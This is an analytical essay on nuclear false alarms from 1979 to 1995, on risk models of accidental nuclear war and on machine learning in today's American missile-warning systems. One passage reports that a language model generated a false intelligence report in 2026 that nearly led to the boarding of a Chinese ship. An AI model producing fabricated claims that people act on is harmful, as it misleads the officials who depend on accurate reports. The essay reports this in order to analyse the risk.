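Officials were reluctant to invite more scrutiny. In July 1980 Stuart Eizenstat, Carter's domestic policy adviser, suggested a White House study of accidental nuclear war. *Meeting with Eizenstat on WH Study of Accidental Nuclear War* (Odom, 1980) argued against it. Odom wrote that the Pentagon had already done a large study and that another could lead to arguments about weaknesses in the command system, "debates we cannot win". He was not trying to hide a particular alarm, and the Pentagon had briefed Congress. But a White House study might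 have collected the scattered records of earlier alarms while the people involved still remembered them.

Far less is publicly known about Soviet and Russian false alarms, because the archives are closed and nobody has published anything like NORAD's conference counts. September 1983 was probably not Oko's only serious false alarm, given how unreliable the system was in its first years.

Other nuclear-armed states publish almost nothing about false warnings. This probably matters less for the Cold War than it seems, since a country without a large early-warning system has fewer ways to get a false alarm. It matters more now that China has early-warning satellites and radars.

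### Would a serious alarm have leaked?

There is a good argument that the missing alarms were mostly minor, because a serious alarm involves many people, and some of them talk. Ten fighters and a Boeing 747 took off during the alarm of 9 November 1979, and newspapers had the story two days later. The Washington Post reported the alarm of 3 June on 6 June, the day the fault came back. Even the Soviet alarm of 1983 became public within two years of the end of the Soviet Union. Once such a story is public, journalists and campaigners repeat it for decades. By contrast, the alarm of 28 May, which lasted a few seconds and moved no forces, stayed unknown for 32 years.

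The Soviet exercise of March 1980 doesn't fit this argument well. SAC changed its readiness and the president's airborne command post began to move, but the press seems not to have learned of either. Soon after Hart and Goldwater revealed the threat assessment conferences, Phillips listed them in *How Likely Is 'Accidental' Nuclear War?*, a Harvard Crimson article. For both the March conference and Mount Hebo, she wrote only "No public information on the action taken". The details of the March alert became public 44 years after it happened.

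Whether a false alarm leaks also depends on what outsiders can see, which may have little to do with how close anyone came to believing the warning. Petrov's alarm frightened a room full of officers, but no aircraft took off and no missile crews talked about it on television. If a similar alarm happened at another Soviet post and the duty officer never gave an interview, it could still be unknown today.

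Retelling can also make the list too long. Phillips counted five threat assessment conferences instead of four by including 6 June 1980, as GAO did. Votintsev dated Petrov's alarm to July 1983, so someone compiling a list without checking could easily count it twice.

### Estimating the missing number

Nobody has produced a defensible estimate of the total, but a rough calculation is possible for American computer and communications faults. NORAD began linking its warning systems into a network in 1972, according to the National Security Archive. At two or three faults a year, there would have been about 17 to 25 by June 1980. The public record identifies only a handful, so a dozen or more are probably missing from it. This assumes a constant rate, although NORAD's main computer system came into service only in 1979. Most of the faults may also have produced garbled data that nobody would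 have taken for an attack, so the calculation is not an estimate of missing attack warnings.

For the more serious alarms, one could borrow a method that ecologists use to count fish. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch. If half of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about half of the population. With two lists of events in place of two catches, the formula is:

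*estimated total = events on the first list × events on the second list ÷ events on both*

Hart and Goldwater list four threat assessment conferences for 1979 and the first half of 1980. Odom's released notes cover three from the same period: Mount Hebo, the Soviet exercise and 3 June. All three are on the senators' list, so the estimate is 4 × 3 ÷ 3, or four, with none missing. If the PARCS track that Odom mentioned in October 1979 had also led to a conference, his notes would cover four, three of them on the senators' list, and the estimate would rise to 4 × 4 ÷ 3, or a little over five.

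The method works only if the two lists are independent, and these are not, because Odom heard about alarms from the Pentagon and the senators got their list from the same military. A conference that the Pentagon failed to record or chose not to disclose could be missing from both, so the true number could be higher. Still, the close match suggests that the American list of threat assessment conferences for those 18 months is missing few. Nobody can do this calculation for the Soviet Union, because there is no official list.

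## How close did the four alarms come to a nuclear launch?

Calling a false alarm a near miss can mean that officers believed it for a few minutes, that aircraft took off, or that a president was one decision away from firing missiles. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists 60 incidents but does not rate how close each one came, because experts disagree.

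The disagreement is easier to handle if we define closeness by the steps that remained between an alarm and a launch order, and how likely each step was to prevent a launch. By this definition, a duty officer's fear matters little compared with a commander's willingness to act on a single sensor.

### From a warning to a launch order

Several people had to take an American false alarm seriously before it could lead to a launch. The duty officers assessed it first, and then NORAD's commander had to judge whether an attack was under way. According to Marsh, the commander reported high confidence if two kinds of sensor agreed and low confidence if they did not. High confidence led to a missile attack conference, where the president would decide whether to fire.

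A launch took several more minutes after that decision, because someone had to encrypt the order and the crews had to decrypt it, check that it was real and unlock the missiles. Marsh allowed three minutes for this but thought six more realistic, to account for "shock, confusion, dismay, denial". She estimated that the president would have 14 to 21 minutes to decide during an ICBM attack, but at most three, and possibly none, during a submarine attack. Her ICBM estimate is longer than Blair's limit of ten minutes, partly because she allowed only about a minute for each conference.

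Some top commanders also had this power, under instructions that delegated it to them in advance. But Blair, whom the National Security Archive cites, says they had to wait for confirmation of an attack. There is no sign that anyone used these instructions during any of the four alarms.

Everything American commanders did with their forces in 1979 and 1980 was reversible. SAC could have recalled even bombers already in the air. The missile crews needed a separate order, so moving the aircraft did not directly bring a missile launch closer.

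An American false alarm could have led to a launch indirectly, if Soviet officers had noticed the American alert and raised their own. Reporters asked the Pentagon about this "chain reaction" after the June alarms. According to the National Security Archive, an unnamed official would not rule it out, and said of the Soviet side, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do".

According to Podvig, a Soviet satellite alarm went through the command centres of the early-warning army and the Air Defence Forces to the General Staff. If the General Staff and the political leaders believed the alarm, they could issue a preliminary command, which prepared the forces to retaliate but did not launch any weapons.

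| Alarm | Highest level it reached | What the forces did | What still stood before a launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| **November 1979** | Threat assessment conference | Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off | A high-confidence judgment by NORAD, the president's decision, the launch crews |
| **June 1980** | Threat assessment conference, on 3 June | Bomber crews started engines and one command aircraft took off | The same as in 1979 |
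| **September 1983** | The main early-warning command post, perhaps the General Staff | Nothing that is publicly known | Higher headquarters, the radars, the leaders' decision, the launch crews |
| **January 1995** | The early-warning command centre, perhaps Yeltsin | Some orders to raise readiness, according to Blair | At least Yeltsin's decision, the General Staff's order and the launch crews |

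*Appendix and Supplement to "Analyzing and Reducing the Risks"* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) compares the two Russian alarms to American procedures, treating the 1983 alarm as roughly a threat assessment conference and the 1995 alarm as roughly a missile attack conference. That would make the 1995 alarm the closest of the four to a nuclear launch, although the Norwegian rocket that triggered it was a single object flying away from Russia. The level an alarm reaches is a poor guide to danger on its own, because it depends partly on how quickly the system passes alarms up.

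### The American alarms

Hart and Goldwater rejected any suggestion that the United States had been "close to unleashing nuclear war" in June 1980. They pointed out that senior civilian and military leaders controlled the many further steps between starting a bomber's engines and sending it to attack. The record supports them, since no SAC bomber taxied, nobody convened a missile attack conference, and the sensors that NORAD's commander needed for a high-confidence judgment detected nothing.

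The senators' verdict covered only the June alarms, but most of their reasoning also applies to the November alarm, which reached the same level even though the sensors just as clearly detected nothing. The November alarm was probably more dangerous, because every command post saw the same coherent mass attack, whereas the numbers in June changed erratically and differed between posts. If the satellites had been out of order that November morning, officers would have had much less reason to doubt that the attack was real.

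Harold Brown went further than the senators and told Carter that human safeguards left "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken". That claim was too strong, because the safeguards had been shown to work only in peacetime with all the sensors running.

Blair thought the safeguards had become weaker. Until launch under attack entered the war plan in the late 1970s, commanders expected to confirm that a Soviet attack was in progress or had already happened before they retaliated. The option was still quite new when the simulated attack appeared on NORAD's screens. Odom objected to it that autumn, partly because the American missiles would hit "empty Soviet silos". Another critique from within the Carter administration was that policy should not force a president to decide in a few minutes, even though he could.

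Blair's argument makes the last steps before a launch look less secure, but neither American alarm reached those steps. Either one would first have needed a high-confidence judgment from a NORAD commander whose satellites and radars showed no missiles. Blair's criticism applies better to a false alarm that came from the sensors themselves, as when sunlight triggered Oko. In a 2005 memo, Podvig suggested that America's launch-on-warning posture might be a bigger problem than Russia's. If he is right, an alarm like Petrov's would have been more dangerous in the American warning system than in the Soviet one.

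### What would Moscow have done?

How much Petrov mattered depends largely on how his superiors would have responded to a report of five missiles. In the popular version, the Soviet Union was ready to launch as soon as its sensors indicated an attack, so his judgment was almost the last safeguard against war.

Podvig disagrees, arguing that Soviet planners structured their forces to absorb a nuclear strike and retaliate with whatever survived. In the 1980s they began preparing to launch while an attack was still arriving, since even a well-coordinated strike could not hit every silo at once. But he says that this option, too, required nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before any launch. He thinks that in 1983 the General Staff would at most have issued the preliminary command.

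That would still have been serious. Soviet forces would have gone to a higher state of readiness in a year when their leaders already feared a Western first strike, and American intelligence might have noticed the change. There would also have been one fewer safeguard. But a launch would have needed a second mistake, such as a false report of nuclear explosions.

The evidence on Soviet policy is poor. The National Security Archive calls Soviet nuclear strategy "largely undocumented", and what it has found gives some support to both sides. Soviet officials at first thought launch on warning was impossible because their warning systems were not good enough. By the early 1980s they had some capability to launch under attack, mainly because they had hardened missiles such as the SS-18 against nearby nuclear explosions. This fits Podvig's account fairly well, since such hardening is most useful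 if you expect to launch missiles while warheads are exploding nearby. Perimeter, the Soviet system for semi-automatic retaliation, was also designed for use after nuclear explosions had occurred.

Blair, however, argued that launch on warning became central to Soviet and later Russian strategy as the warning systems improved. The Archive adds that remarks by Vladimir Putin in October 2018 strongly suggest such a posture. Those remarks are weak evidence about 1983, because equipment and plans could have changed in the intervening 35 years.

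Podvig sounded less sure in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* (2006), where he noted that Russia had never disclosed how far it relied on launch on warning and wrote that the chance of a mistaken launch was "not zero even during peacetime". He considered a false warning harder to guard against than a rogue crew or a broken component. Designers can build a command system to block an unauthorised launch, but during a false warning the system does what it should do in a real attack. He worried most about a false report of a large-scale attack, which is consistent with his view that five missiles would not have been enough.

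The radars were another safeguard in 1983, independent of Petrov. They could not have helped him in his first ten minutes, but they should have started to detect real missiles about halfway through the supposed flight. The appendix by Barrett and colleagues estimates that Soviet leaders facing an ICBM attack would most likely have had 16 minutes to decide if they acted on one kind of sensor, and 11 if they waited for two. Leaders who waited would have learned that the radars had detected nothing. To launch anyway, they would have had to trust a report of five missiles from a satellite system that had been in service for less than a year.

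Petrov probably did not prevent a nuclear war by himself. But his call gave his superiors a reason to distrust the computer before they had to decide anything, and Podvig admits that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had kept silent or confirmed the alarm.

### Three out of ten

Opinions differ most about the 1995 alarm. Peter Vincent Pry, a former CIA official quoted by Russia Matters, called it "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". He argued that no leader of a nuclear power had ever before opened his nuclear briefcase in response to what seemed to be a real threat, with an immediate launch possible. Joseph Cirincione, an American arms-control specialist, wrote in 2013 that Yeltsin's senior officers had probably told him he had to launch.

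Podvig told Russia Matters that he would "probably give it 3 out of 10", and that far more serious incidents had occurred during the Cold War. His reasons were that the Russian system was not designed to respond to a single missile and that its standard procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions.

A score of three out of ten is a ranking, not a probability. Still, Podvig's case is stronger than Pry's, which depends on both a live alarm in Yeltsin's briefcase and a real possibility that he would use it. The first is disputed. On the second, Cirincione introduced his claim about the officers' advice with "we believe", and the quotation names no witness. Sokov had heard that the alert never reached the launch crews, and Blair, who took the incident seriously, said that mobile missiles stayed in their garages.

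A Russian reference work edited by Podvig himself makes Pry's account more plausible. According to a passage quoted in the appendix by Barrett and colleagues, the warning system can transmit a "missile attack" signal on radar data alone, though the radars may have to track for longer and meet stricter criteria. The lack of a satellite report would therefore not by itself have stopped the 1995 alarm from going up the chain of command. And if the rocket had been a Trident heading for Moscow, Russian leaders would have had hardly any time to wait for more evidence. The appendix puts their most likely decision time in a submarine attack at effectively zero.

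Leaders with so little time have to act almost at once on whatever the radar shows, unless they have a plan for retaliating after they have been hit. The danger of the 1995 alarm therefore depended mostly on whether Yeltsin and his generals trusted their surviving forces to retaliate, and no public document shows whether they did.

### The same alarm on a worse day

Scott Sagan's argument does not depend on any of the four alarms having come close to causing a launch. He thought that if an alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious political crisis, American officials might have been jumpier and "launched bomber aircraft or worse".

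Any one false alarm was unlikely to coincide with a missile test. In 1979 NORAD held 78 conferences about launches or other signals that might have threatened North America. If each conference and the false alarm lasted ten minutes, the chance of an overlap was 78 × 20 ÷ 525,600, or about 1 in 340. The chance might be higher during a large Soviet exercise, when many launches could happen within a few days.

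Bad political timing is more worrying because a crisis can last for weeks. A crisis makes a warning more believable and removes some safeguards. Michael Wallace, a Canadian political scientist who studied accidental war, told Banner (1986), in *Untrustworthy PALS*, that "during a crisis, they take the locks off". He meant especially the electronic locks on American nuclear weapons in Europe, which commanders planned to release early so the weapons would be ready. He also thought that a person with only a minute to decide would fall back on standard procedures and do no better than a computer.

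Russian procedures may loosen in a similar way. According to the reference work quoted by Barrett and colleagues, the satellites may matter less in a crisis, when the command system moves from its ordinary mode to a combat mode. Counting the safeguards that remained in November 1979 or September 1983 therefore overstates how many would remain in a crisis.

### Putting numbers on the risk

Several researchers have tried to calculate how long it would take for a false alarm to start a war. Their estimates range from about a year to many thousands of years, mainly because they make different assumptions about how leaders would behave.

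Marsh counted NORAD's six threat assessment conferences in six years as one false alarm a year. If the president were willing to launch when only one kind of sensor reported an attack, the average wait for an accidental war could be as short as a year. If he waited for two kinds to report one, false alarms from both would have to overlap for at least three minutes, the time needed to carry out a launch. In her ICBM case, this meant a second alarm within 27 minutes of the first. The chance of that is 27 minutes out of the 525,600 in a year, or about 0.00005, which she converted into an expected wait of at least 19,467 years.

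The second figure is correct only if the two alarms are unrelated, but in June 1980 a single fault in a minicomputer had already produced false reports of both submarine-launched missiles and ICBMs.

*Probing the Improbable* (2008) explains why very small estimates like this deserve suspicion. The chance that the model is wrong can matter more than the number it produces. The paper's examples include the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, whose designers understood the physics but left a lithium-7 reaction out of their model. Fallout from the test irradiated a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that Marsh's assumption of independence fails, and that the true risk is then 1 percent a year. This possibility alone adds a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, about twice her whole estimate.

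Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) concluded in *Accidental Nuclear War* that if both superpowers adopted launch on warning, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises.

A rough calculation shows how such a high figure can arise. NORAD held 999 conferences on possible threats in seven years, so a 30-day crisis would bring about 12. Suppose that officers take 3.5 minutes on average to resolve one, and that the times follow an exponential distribution, in which long delays are rare but possible. The chance that a given conference is still unresolved after *t* minutes is then:

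*chance unresolved = e^(−t ÷ 3.5)*

The chance that a single alarm lasts ten minutes is about 6 percent, and the chance that at least one of the 12 lasts that long is about 50 percent. The second figure rises to 96 percent if leaders have only five minutes and falls to 4 percent if they have 20.

The result is therefore extremely sensitive to decision time, and nobody has checked whether resolution times follow this pattern. The conferences also included real Soviet launches, as Marsh objected. Most importantly, an unresolved alarm would not lead to a launch unless someone decided to launch because of it. The study is better read as an argument against launch on warning in a crisis than as a forecast.

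In 2013, Barrett and colleagues built the most detailed public model of how false alarms could lead to nuclear war. It multiplies the rate of false alarms by the chance that an alarm reaches the top leaders and the chance that they then launch. They ran the calculation 10,000 times, drawing the inputs from ranges. For instance, they assumed that the chance of a US–Russian crisis was between 0 and 6 percent a year, most likely 2 percent, and that a crisis lasted 13 to 30 days. The median chance of inadvertent nuclear war was 0.9 percent a year, and 90 percent of the results fell between 0.02 and 7 percent. When they assumed that leaders would launch only during a crisis, the median fell to 0.3 percent.

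Decision times and the chance that leaders would fire were among the inputs that affected the result most. The median fell from 0.9 to 0.3 percent if both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, which would give leaders more time. Taking both countries' forces off alert half of the time cut it to 0.5 percent.

There is hardly any data on how likely leaders are to launch in response to a false alarm. The model starts by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then adjusts for the times when leaders faced a top-level false alarm and did not launch. After *n* such cases, the average chance of a launch next time is 1 ÷ (*n* + 2). The model includes one case, the Norwegian rocket, which gives one in three. If Podvig is right that the alarm never reached Yeltsin, there are no cases and the chance rises to one in two, so evidence that the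 1995 incident was harmless would, oddly, raise the model's estimate of the risk.

The same formula determines how often a threat assessment conference leads to a missile attack conference, and it largely sets the result for calm periods. If Russia had alarms at the American rate of six in seven years, the two countries together would have had about 1.7 a year, or 63 between 1975 and 2012. If none of those had led to a missile attack conference, the chance that the next one would is 1 in 65. Multiplying 1.7 by 1/65 and then by 1/3 gives 0.9 percent a year. With half as many alarms, the chance for each would rise to 1 in 34, because there would be fewer harmless ones to learn from, and the result would still be 0.8 percent. This part of the model therefore depends mostly on how many years have passed without a disaster, and Barrett and colleagues noticed that their estimates did not fall in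 proportion to the number of false alarms.

They also assumed that the Russian system works much like the American one. If Podvig is right that Russia would wait for nuclear explosions before launching, Russian false alarms would contribute almost nothing to the estimate, which would fall by about half.

Other researchers estimated the risk of nuclear war from any cause and got similar figures. Hellman, a Stanford professor, put the risk that deterrence fails at about 1 percent a year, and elsewhere gave a range of roughly 0.3 to 3 percent. Rethink Priorities, a research group, combined historical evidence, expert opinion and forecasts to get 1.1 percent a year for any nuclear war and 0.38 percent for one between the United States and Russia. *What Are the Odds?* (Lundgren 2018) put the chance of nuclear war over a 66-year period at more than 50 percent, which works out to a little over 1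 percent a year.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks because Barrett and colleagues took their crisis rate from Hellman, and all these researchers were working from the same few decades of history. Someone who knew only that 66 years had passed without a nuclear war could put 66 into the formula above and get 1.5 percent.

### Why survival proves little

The lack of an accidental nuclear war rules out only high levels of risk. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 37 years without one are enough to reject, with 95 percent confidence, an annual risk above about 8 percent. Few people believed it was that high. The lack of such a war since June 1980 is only weak evidence for choosing between the more realistic figures of 1 percent and 0.1 percent. Someone who first thought the two equally likely should now favour the lower one by only about 60 to 40.

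The record is also subject to survivorship bias. If a false alarm had led to a full-scale nuclear war, far fewer people would be alive to study the record, and perhaps nobody would be writing papers about the success of human safeguards. A large nuclear war would probably leave some survivors, so the record is still useful evidence, but the bias is a reason to give it less weight.

In most of the years in the record, leaders also did not expect missiles within hours. Barrett and colleagues based their most likely crisis rate on a single case, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which happened ten years before NORAD began linking its warning systems into a network.

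## What does machine learning do in missile warning today?

The American missile-warning system already uses machine learning, according to the company that wrote some of its newest software. In machine learning, engineers give a program many examples and it adjusts itself until its answers fit them, whereas ordinary software follows rules written by a programmer. According to the latest public evidence, two other American projects had got only as far as a trial and a request for bids, respectively.

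A warning system could use machine learning to classify the signals from one sensor, for instance by distinguishing a missile from other hot spots. It could also use machine learning to combine data from several sensors into one assessment, and to summarise the situation for the officers who have to judge it.

| Use | In service | Tested, requested or suggested | What the public descriptions leave out |
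|---|---|---|---|
| **Classifying signals** | Yes, in satellite ground software, by the contractor's account | A filter for false missile tracks (tested), a tool to identify missile types (suggested) | Error rates, and which steps use machine learning |
| **Combining sensors** | A system that combines warning data, though perhaps without machine learning | A tool that gives each alert a confidence score (requested in 2026) | How anyone would check the scores |
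| **Summarising for officers** | General-purpose AI tools for military staff | Readable displays, as part of the same 2026 request | Whether warning crews use the general tools |

### Classifying the signals

The filter is called False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning. A track is a series of detections that software has joined into the path of one object, and a false track is one that doesn't follow a missile. Sodders reported in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (2023) that the US Space Force follows more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. The false alarms are mostly false tracks, not warnings of an attack on the United States, and a real event is presumably any missile launch, including a test.

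Together, the two figures imply only about five real missiles a month. That seems low for a period when Russia was firing missiles at Ukraine, so the figures may be counts of different things. Either way, officers look at far more false tracks than real ones.

The filter uses dozens of features of each track, such as speed and altitude. In a trial on more than 100,000 tracks, it removed 80 percent of the false ones without removing any real ones. Based on the monthly figure, this would leave officers with about 40 tracks a day instead of more than 200.

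The perfect record on real missiles is limited evidence of reliability, because the trial may have included few of them. At 1,200 to one, 100,000 tracks would include only about 83 missiles, and a filter that missed 3.5 percent of missiles would still have about a one in twenty chance of identifying all 83. The trial may have included many more than 83, but Sodders does not give the number.

It is also unclear whether operators would still see the tracks that the filter rejects. Sodders wrote that the filter would reduce the number of false events they see. But John Stengel of Northrop Grumman, the company developing it, told the trade publication C4ISRNET in early 2024 that it would mark unlikely tracks and still show them to the operator. If operators see everything, the filter can't hide a real missile from them, but it saves them less work.

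The filter was due in service by early 2025. In November 2026, Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* still described what it could do "if successful".

The evidence that machine learning is in service comes from another program, FORGE, which processes data from infrared satellites. The Space Force accepted FORGE's second delivery for operations on 23 September 2025. SciTec (2025), which wrote the processing software, said it had put "AI/ML throughout the stack", meaning at every layer, and that this was helping crews detect stealthier threats sooner. Space Systems Command, which buys the Space Force's equipment, also promised faster detection and more accuracy in its official release, but did not mention machine learning.

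FORGE probably uses machine learning, since a contractor is unlikely to invent a feature of software that its customer uses every day. But SciTec was advertising its product, and "AI/ML" can mean anything from a large neural network to a simple statistical method. Neither release explains which tasks FORGE uses machine learning for or how often it makes mistakes.

### Training without an attack

Engineers train a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, on recorded tracks whose causes they already know. The program scores how likely each track is to be a missile, compares the score with the right answer and adjusts its internal settings to reduce the error. Engineers then test it on tracks that were not used in training. They also choose a threshold, and the program rejects any track that scores below it.

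Setting the threshold involves the same trade-off between false alarms and missed missiles that Hart and Goldwater described in 1980. A better classifier makes fewer mistakes of both kinds, but someone still has to decide how many missed missiles to risk.

Nobody has ever launched a large nuclear missile attack, so engineers have no recordings of one. They can use data from missile tests, space launches and conventional wars. These data show what a missile looks like, but not what hundreds would look like at once, with decoys among them and some sensors jammed or destroyed. They also teach a classifier to recognise missiles, which is different from recognising an attack. The Soviet training launches of March 1980, for instance, involved real missiles but were not an attack.

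Engineers can fill some of the gap with synthetic examples. *Learning to Detect with Constant False Alarm Rate* (2022), a paper on detection in general, calls it standard to add synthetic targets to recordings of real noise. But these targets contain only what the engineers thought to include.

Outside researchers have much less data. *Deep learning based infrared small object segmentation* (2025) describes one public collection of 1,326 infrared images and another, of ships seen from space, with only 48. The Space Force had over 100,000 tracks for its trial, but outsiders can't use them to check its results.

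Invented examples also affect what a confidence score means. The 2022 paper describes a common shortcut, which is to put a target in half of the examples. Suppose a classifier trained this way gives a track a 99 percent chance of being a missile. Those odds of 99 to 1 are based on missiles and false tracks being equally common. If there are really 1,200 false tracks for every missile, the odds are 99 to 1,200, or a chance of about 8 percent.

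Engineers can correct the score if they know the true proportion, and they can check it by counting how many tracks with a given score turn out to be missiles. They can do this for everyday tracks, because thousands arrive each month, but not for a score meant to give the probability of a nuclear attack.

### Combining the sensors

The unit that provides American missile warning operates three constellations of infrared satellites and two types of ground radar, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Operations Command Achieves Key Milestone with Operational Acceptance of FORGE Delivery*. Software already combines such data. *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN* records a written exchange between senators and Correll, the nominee to lead US Strategic Command. The senators referred to a Space Command system that "fuses the data from these sensors". Correll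 wanted to add data from sensors outside the traditional warning network to make warnings more accurate. Neither he nor the senators mentioned machine learning in that part of the exchange.

The Pentagon is now looking for software that would go further. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes a request for a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine", with bids due on 24 September 2026. The software would combine radar, satellite imagery, video and classified intelligence reports, and show results within five seconds of receiving data, preferably within two. It would produce "confidence-scored alerts" for human analysts or automated systems. The request concerns missile defense and threats in space, so the tool might never be part of nuclear warning.

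A single score can hide a disagreement between sensors. Suppose a satellite detection multiplies the odds of an attack by 1,000, while a working radar that detects nothing divides them by 100. Together they multiply the odds by 10. One weak satellite detection, with no radar in range, could also multiply them by 10. The score is the same, but in the first case an officer should immediately ask why the radar detected nothing. The display needs to show what each sensor reported as well as the combined score.

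Combining the data in one program also weakens dual phenomenology, because one fault could then affect the data from both kinds of sensor.

### Summaries in plain language

The Pentagon has given its whole staff a general-purpose AI platform, according to Space Systems Command's *The Guardian’s Edge*. The article also suggests a tool to help warning crews identify the type of missile they are tracking, but only as an example of what the Space Force could build.

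An incident outside missile warning shows how a language model, a program that generates text, could mislead officers. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a language model to produce it, according to Biddle's *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (2026). The military prepared to intercept and board the ship. Officials found the error shortly before the planned operation, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026).

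A false report got past enough people to set a military operation in motion. Biddle's title overstates the evidence, though, since boarding a ship would not necessarily have started a war. The officials who caught the false report had much longer to do so than the few minutes a missile warning allows.

### Would it give leaders more time?

The officials in charge of these programs mostly talk about speed and accuracy. Anita McCorvey, whose team proposed the false-track filter, said that data are "worthless" if they are inaccurate or arrive too late. Bartley Stewart, the data and AI officer at Space Systems Command, wants to help people make decisions faster, with less mental load and more certain data.

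They have a good argument, because the number of false tracks is likely to grow. Stengel pointed out that more sensitive sensors produce more of them. Without better software, crews would have to look at more tracks or raise the threshold and risk missing a missile.

Supporters outside the military, such as Messmer (2025) in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, argue that faster analysis could give leaders more time to decide and to de-escalate. But infrared satellites already detect an ICBM about a minute after launch, so even instant detection would add only about a minute to a decision that leaders might have to make in ten. The gain could be larger for a faint missile that older software would have detected late or missed.

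Human assessment takes longer. In November 1979, officers needed six to eight minutes to dismiss the simulated attack. Software could shorten this without removing any checks by showing them the state of every sensor at once. If it showed only a confident conclusion, officers might also decide faster, but because they were tempted to skip the checks.

More time would be especially valuable to a country that plans to launch on warning. In written testimony to Congress that April, Gebara (2026) said China was shifting towards this posture and put its arsenal at more than 600 deliverable warheads. If he is right, the quality of China's warning software matters more than it used to, whether or not it uses machine learning. The same applies to Russia, which is short of warning satellites and so has fewer views to compare. The American program documents don't describe either country's software.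 China's president and Joe Biden agreed to keep AI out of launch decisions, but AI could still help produce the warnings that leaders would base those decisions on.

### The technical objections

Classifiers can be unreliable on inputs unlike those in their training data, a problem called distribution shift. Stengel acknowledged a version of this problem when he said that engineers have to add new foreign weapons to the training data. Until they do, the software can classify a new missile only by its resemblance to old ones.

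Messmer's broader version of the objection is that there is little data from nuclear crises, so a system trained on other crises could misread a nuclear one. This argument is strong against software that tries to judge an enemy's intentions, but weaker against a program that only recognises rocket exhaust, since a missile burns its fuel in much the same way in a crisis as in a test.

She also objects that people can't easily follow how neural networks reach their answers, so an operator may not have the time or information to challenge a mistake. She cites the American Patriot air-defense system, which shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 although people were supervising it. But Patriot followed rules that programmers had written, so the case is better evidence that people can fail to overrule a machine in time than that neural networks are especially dangerous. Conventional software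 can be hard to understand too. After the November 1979 false alarm, NORAD's investigators spent four months trying to reproduce the fault and could not.

An enemy might also try to deceive a classifier. If the enemy knew that the classifier relied on speed, shape and altitude, it could fly a missile in an unusual way so that the software rejected it, or build decoys that the software accepted. This would be hard to do reliably, because the enemy could not see how the American software had classified its attempts. But the United States learns what foreign missiles look like partly by watching foreign tests, so another country could, in principle, make its tests misleading.

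Deception is harder if the software also checks the sensors. Agahi suggests using AI to look for unusual patterns that point to a broken sensor or bad data. Training data for this are plentiful because working sensors produce normal readings all day. But a real attack would also produce readings the software had never seen, and the software might report them as a fault.

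## What would a machine-learning system have done with the same four alarms?

A better classifier would have dealt directly with only one of the four alarms, the Soviet one in 1983, when software wrongly labelled a satellite's real signal as missiles. In the two American cases the satellites and radars had correctly detected nothing, and in 1995 the Russian radar was tracking a real rocket.

Nobody appears to have run the original signals through machine-learning software and published the result. The closest work is *AI nuclear integration*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about two experiments. The first put 113 people in a situation like Petrov's, in which an AI system indicated that a nuclear attack was likely but warning data they could interpret themselves suggested otherwise. The second used two language models as participants. Both experiments tested how participants responded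 to a warning, not the software that would have produced it.

Replaying the four alarms through a machine-learning system would require recordings that are mostly secret or lost. The Soviet investigators had little telemetry even in 1983, and Russia has not released its radar data from 1995. Some of the false missile counts from June 1980 are public, but they are wrong digits in a message rather than sensor signals. For now, anyone asking the question has to reason from the known details of each fault.

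### Three imaginary programs

Suppose the warning centres had three programs. A signal classifier sorts whatever one sensor detects into missiles and everything else. A combining program uses data from all the sensors to calculate the chance of an attack. A summary program turns the result into a map and a few sentences for the duty officers.

Suppose also that the sensors, communication lines and people stay as they were, and that engineers can train the programs only on data they could have had at the time. The programs advise officers but cannot launch anything. The likely results are then:

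| Alarm | Signal classifier | Combining program | Summary program | What could have exposed the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **November 1979** | No missiles at the sensors, but a mass attack if it processed NORAD's simulated data | An attack, unless it also had data straight from the sensors | A convincing account of a mass attack | A check on where the data came from |
| **June 1980** | No missiles, correctly | No attack, correctly | At SAC, possibly a growing attack | A comparison of NORAD's message with the sensors |
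| **September 1983** | Missiles, unless its training data included similar reflections | Uncertain until the radars could detect missiles | Five missiles, perhaps with high confidence | More training data, or a different viewing angle |
| **January 1995** | A missile, probably a Trident | One missile, with no launches from American missile fields | A possible attack or a research rocket, depending on the launch notice | The launch notice |

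### 1979: a model trained on simulations

In November 1979, a classifier at the satellite ground stations would have processed real data and reported no missiles. The false data appeared further along, inside NORAD's computers, where a classifier would have processed the simulated attack.

A machine-learning system would probably have labelled the November 1979 data as an attack. Engineers have no recordings of a mass nuclear attack, so they would have had to train the system on simulated ones, perhaps from the same software that NORAD used for its tests. The November scenario would then have closely resembled the training examples labelled "attack".

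Training could even have made the classifier more likely to flag a simulated attack than a real one. Simulated data often differ from real data in small ways, such as having less noise or more regular timing. If every attack in the training data was simulated and every quiet day was real, the classifier could tell them apart just by detecting signs of simulation. Engineers could reduce this problem by adding simulated quiet days, so that those signs no longer predicted an attack.

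The combining program might have done no better. If the test scenario included satellite and radar reports, the program would have calculated a high chance of attack because the two kinds of sensor agreed. It would have needed a separate connection to the real sensors to find the contradiction the officers noticed.

The most direct remedy is to check where the data came from. Each sensor site could use a secret key to calculate a short code from each message and send the code with it. The receiving computer would repeat the calculation and reject any message with the wrong code. Test software without the keys could not produce valid codes. Nobody found out how the simulation reached the screens, so the safest place for this check would be the last step before the display.

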